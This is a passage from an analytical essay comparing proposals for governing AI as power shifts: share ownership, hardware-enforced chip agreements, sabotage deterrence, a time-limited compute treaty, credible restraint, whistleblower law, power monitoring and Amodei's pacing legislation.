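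He argues that property law is older and better tested than any scheme invented for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the companies' independence, and a rival government could buy a stake instead of starting a race. He adds that a nationalised American project would exclude about 96% of the world's population. Even if all US citizens owned it equally, it would score about 0.96 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

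Owning most of a company's shares does not guarantee control of it, though. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the last class could go to founders and other key parties. If a company had 900 million shares in the first class, 98 million in the second and 2 million in the third, the classes would carry 900 million, 980 million and 2,000 million votes. The owners of the third class would hold 0.2% of the shares and 51.5% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but company law also allows them to be concentrated this way.

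Share ownership adapts well when a new company overtakes the leader. If the newcomer sells shares to the public, investors can sell their shares in the old leader and buy the newcomer's without renegotiating a treaty. Share ownership adapts less well to a stronger host government. Under Bostrom's model, the host keeps its power to block products, so a foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept its shares during the June 2026 order but still lost access to the models.

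Bostrom would make expropriation harder by placing data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. This protection works only while the company needs those particular data centres, a weakness it shares with MacAskill's kill switches.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

Other proposals try to stop AI from changing the balance of power between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one version, the processor proves to other countries how the owner has used the chip, for example that the chip hasn't helped train a model above an agreed size. In a stricter version, the chip won't run forbidden computations, and any change to the rules takes effect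 only after the participating states sign it cryptographically.

States could use such chips to make each other two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead, for instance by capping computing power, sharing access to the best models or letting states veto each other's training runs. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead as long as it doesn't build weapons that threaten other states, such as defences that would make their nuclear missiles useless. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer the second kind. Lagging states may insist on the first while they still have bargaining power, because nobody can list in advance all the technologies a far more advanced rival might invent.

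To test whether states would keep such an agreement, Aarne and Petrie assume that if both sides cooperate, "the current rough geopolitical balance of power will be preserved". They give this outcome a value of 1. If *U* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win, neither side gains by cheating when:

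U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 0.74. To gain from cheating, a party would need odds of about three to one in its favor, which Aarne and Petrie think unlikely if the chips reveal cheating quickly.

The result depends a good deal on the assumption about the balance of power. Cooperation might be worth only 0.8 to a state that expected to decline even under the agreement, perhaps because its rival used permitted AI systems better. That state would cheat if *w* were above about 0.59 (0.8 ÷ 1.35). With a 65% chance of winning, it would therefore break an agreement that it would keep in the original model. So an agreement that limits training but ignores how countries use AI could become unstable even if nobody built a forbidden model.

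The chips don't yet exist in a form that rival powers would trust. Aarne and Petrie also worry that one state might find a flaw, free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the update that would fix everyone else's. They therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than automatic rules, because a state that detected cheating could respond at once.

### Deterrence by sabotage

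Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would preserve the balance of power with threats. Their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying data centres. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so the state would intervene. If every government expected this response, none would attempt a monopoly.

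Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, doubts that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Governments would also know too little about a rival's progress to justify a war, and they would have no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent the attack. Meanwhile, both sides would watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

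MAIM depends on both states remaining vulnerable. It would work best between two countries with similar abilities, and would weaken if one of them learned to protect its data centres or hide its training runs. It is also designed for competition between states that can see each other's programmes. A company that gained power through a private model, or a third country that caught up with a cheaper method, might get much less attention.

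Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, collect better intelligence, keep investing in AI, and make their societies harder to damage. He considers the last measure the most important. If a country can absorb an attack and still retaliate, its rival gains little by striking first. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to reach some fields years before others, so no single moment would let one country dominate. His plan therefore tolerates gradual shifts in power better than MAIM does, but it would be likely to fail if AI sped up its own development as sharply as Cotra thinks possible.

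### A treaty with an end date

The designers of an agreement to limit AI also have to decide when the limits should end. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover countries that want to leave early. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, let either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar clause, which the United States used to leave in 2002.

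Finke considers what might happen if NATO's members and China capped the compute that anyone could use to train a model. A fixed end date for the cap would be easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. Ending the cap after a period without AI accidents would reward anyone who hid an accident, while someone who wanted the cap to continue could cause one deliberately. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with it about which risks mattered.

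Finke proposes settling the cap now and the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve those conditions, since the organisation alone might make them too strict or too loose. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they had agreed on binding cuts. Because AI moves faster than ozone depletion, Finke's restrictions would apply from the first day.

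A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a year's notice, members could still be bound by the cap eight months after the outsider had switched on its data centre. If construction became faster, four months would also be too long. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

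Power could still shift a lot during the five years. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer at the cap could end the period with a model that would take 243 times as much compute to train with today's algorithms (3⁵ = 243). Progress would probably be slower, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. But the treaty would not freeze capabilities, and Finke doesn't claim otherwise.

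A bigger weakness is that the treaty ends if its members don't extend it. A country that expected to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed unlikely. That would stop a small country from ending the treaty, but the United States and China would almost certainly insist on being in the group.

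### Promising restraint before becoming dominant

A state that expects to become much stronger faces the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two reasons why ordinary promises might fail.

The power-shift problem is that a promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when today's penalties for breaking it may no longer matter. A $100 billion deposit that the United States would lose by attacking is a large sum now, but could be trivial once AI had multiplied its economy. The type-shift problem is that the country's intentions may also change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders may become more aggressive once they find they can dominate others. If a rival were 90% sure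 that the current president was restrained, and thought each election had a 25% chance of bringing in an aggressive successor, it would be only about 51% sure after two elections (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75). Washington has adopted and dropped AI policies quickly since January 2025, which gives rivals good reason to worry about this.

Most ways of making a promise believable do little to solve these problems. A government can spend money to show it is sincere, but an aggressive government would spend it too, because it would gain even more from not being attacked before it became dominant. A public promise puts the country's reputation at risk, but a dominant state may not care much about its reputation, and its voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest see more potential in a deposit that the United States would get back only if it kept its word, although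 the sum might have to be enormous.

Another proposal, called a foreclosure guarantee, would make an attack impossible instead of just discouraging it. For example, developers could build AI systems that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, whoever gave the order. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also need to know that there were no secret data centres and that each model would pass the restriction on to the models it helped to build.

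The task becomes easier if rivals are unsure about the threat. Suppose a rival would attack only if it saw more than a 20% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy its independence. If it sees a 50% chance that AI will make American dominance possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would then achieve it, the combined chance of dominance is 30%. The rival would hold back as long as it thought a dominant United States was less than about 67% likely to destroy its independence. If the first two estimates rose to 90% and 80%, American diplomats would have to bring the third below about 28%. Several weak measures together might be enough in the first case but not in the second.

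Patell and Guest add that restraint might need to last only until the rival caught up. Regular diplomacy would help in the meantime by giving the rival fresh evidence of each new government's intentions. Their proposal is one of the few that treat a large shift in power as the normal case. Their pessimism about the hardest version of the problem suggests how much the other proposals rely on trust.

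### Laws that work under a hostile president

A country's own laws face a type-shift problem at every election, because the new officials may not want to enforce them. An essay in Asterisk argues that AI laws should keep working even then. It borrows the idea of "graceful degradation" from engineering, where a well-designed aeroplane can still land after an engine fails.

The main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. Most existing protections apply to people who report violations of the law, but few federal laws cover AI, so an engineer who saw a model develop a dangerous ability might have nothing illegal to report. The bill would also protect reports of security vulnerabilities and of a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer would only need to reasonably believe that the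 problem existed.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court if the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days. An engineer who complained on 1 March 2027 and was still waiting for a decision could go to court at the end of August, even if the president had told the department to protect the company. Federal judges keep their posts when the presidency changes hands, so the law would depend on a group whose power and membership change more slowly than the administration's.

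The department could still get around the rule by rejecting the complaint quickly with a poor explanation. Asterisk accepts this but points out that officials would then have to take a public position, which voters and journalists could criticise. The bill protects the person who reports a danger but does nothing directly about the danger. Six months is also a long time in an industry where the lead changes so often.

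The essay also proposes giving other institutions their own experts. Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995. The federal government could also fund a network of specialists, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help state attorneys general investigate AI products. The commission may offer little protection from a hostile president, since President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. The Asterisk essay recommends that Congress protect the network by law, and acknowledges that creating it would probably take a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber.

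The Asterisk essay acknowledges that dividing authority among courts, states and congressional experts slows down a hostile president but can also slow down one who needs to act quickly against a dangerous model. It argues that the second effect is worth accepting while AI is still spreading through the economy, because nobody yet knows which risks will matter most. That judgement would be harder to defend if a model could do catastrophic damage within days.

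### Monitoring who is gaining power

The designs so far prepare for a change in power but provide no way to detect one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose that governments continuously track how power is distributed among people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI systems. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic power, control over knowledge, control over public narratives, authority that rests on consent, and physical force. Policymakers would look for power becoming concentrated and for knock-on effects, such as a company's control over data giving it influence over public debate.

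Some findings that trigger a response would be numerical, such as a market concentration index above a set level, while others would call for judgement, such as evidence that courts could no longer restrain an agency. Officials might then centralise authority to deal with a dangerous race, or return it to local bodies if central rules had become too rigid. Emergency uses of AI, such as expanded surveillance in a pandemic, would end automatically unless renewed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that these measures would avoid "the brittleness that comes from assuming power distributions remain static".

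This proposal addresses the stability assumption more directly than the others, but it is among the least specific. It doesn't specify who would do the monitoring or who could overrule them. A concentration index can stay the same when the leader changes, and companies that knew the trigger level could split their operations to stay below it. Others would also have reason to seek control of the monitoring body. If a president could appoint its members, a finding that private companies had become too powerful might be used to justify giving the president control of those companies.

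Emergency powers that expire automatically are a more robust safeguard, because they end even if no one notices a problem. An official who wants to keep a surveillance system has to persuade a legislature to renew it, whereas under an open-ended law, critics would have to win a vote to abolish it.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The most prominent domestic proposal comes from the head of a company that it would regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and broader control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers must slow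 down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The government could also block training or releases. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. It also describes the federal law as a minimum, so states could set stricter rules.

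Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related objection to Amodei's September essay. He agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic "is currently winning that AI race".

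Amodei's competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleading on the same day for strict limits. This support doesn't settle the matter, because the leading companies may share a real fear but could also share an interest in rules that later entrants would struggle to afford.

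The details of the waiting period are a better guide to whether it would preserve the current ranking of companies than its supporters' motives are. Suppose one company finishes a model and a competitor finishes an equally good one 60 days later. If both must wait 75 days before using their models for research, the first starts on day 75 and the second on day 135, so the leader keeps its 60-day advantage. If only a model that sets a new record has to wait, the competitor can start on day 60, 15 days before the leader. A summary of the law might describe both versions in the same words, even though only the second would help followers catch up.

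A president could abuse the blocking power, as with export controls. This concern differs from the one Sacks describes. Amodei would give the power to a government that had already used its powers against his own company, so this part of the plan is hard to see as simple self-interest. Embedded evaluators would help limit such abuse if they reported to more than one authority, because the government would then find it harder to invent a safety reason for blocking a model. Stricter state laws would offer some protection in the opposite case, in which the companies captured the federal regulator.

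### The trade-off between flexibility and capture

Whoever gains power can rewrite rules that are easy to change, but rules that are hard to change may fail when power shifts. To see how a voting rule affects both risks, suppose five countries, each deciding independently, must approve changes to an AI agreement. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a change the agreement needs, and a 30% chance of giving in to pressure for a change that serves only the strongest member.

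| Approvals needed | Chance that a needed change passes | Chance that a self-serving change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.2% |

Requiring four approvals looks like a reasonable compromise here. But if the strongest member became so powerful that each country had an 80% chance of giving in to it, a self-serving change would pass as often as a needed one under every rule. To protect themselves, the other members would then need some source of power outside the vote, such as chips or data centres that the strongest member couldn't replace.

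Aarne and Petrie discuss the trade-off between preventing abuse and allowing change for rules built into chips. If every major state must approve each update, none can use the system against another, but the most risk-tolerant state decides how strict the rules can be. A supermajority can act faster, but it might slow down a type of chip that mainly one rival uses. They also describe a ratchet, under which rules could only become looser. That would prevent later abuse of the system, but members couldn't tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees are the extreme case of a rule that is hard to change. The methods used to lock respect for sovereignty into an AI system could also lock in a bad principle, and they would involve suppressing people's ability to correct the system's goals.

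| Proposal | How easily the rules change | Who could capture them | When they would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Hard: two-thirds of votes, with an American veto | The United States | American power falls but its votes don't |
| Bostrom | Fairly easy: shareholders and the host government | Holders of high-vote shares, or the host | The host stops respecting foreign owners |
| Aarne and Petrie, with unanimous updates | Hard: every major state must sign | A state that secretly frees its own chips | One state refuses a needed update |
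| Finke | Hard for five years, then open | A country that gains if the cap ends | An outsider catches up faster than members can leave |
| Asterisk | Hard: Congress must amend the law | Officials who issue rushed decisions | Danger moves faster than the courts |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Easy: triggers shift authority | Whoever controls the measurements | Power moves in a way nobody measures |
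| Amodei | Mixed: Congress sets the law and officials decide when to block | Leading developers or the president | Frontier AI moves beyond American law |

Several proposals use expiry dates to avoid choosing between the two risks. A rule that expires can't stay out of date indefinitely, and removing it doesn't require a large majority. But an expiry date favours whoever prefers what happens after the rule ends. Citizens regain their privacy when an emergency surveillance power expires, whereas the end of Finke's treaty would allow the country with the most chips to start a race. Aarne and Petrie's chips could lock down if their rules expired, which would help a state that had secretly freed its own chips and could block the renewal. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group of states extend the old rules while negotiations continued, though they warn that some states might use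 an extension to avoid stricter rules that everyone had already accepted.
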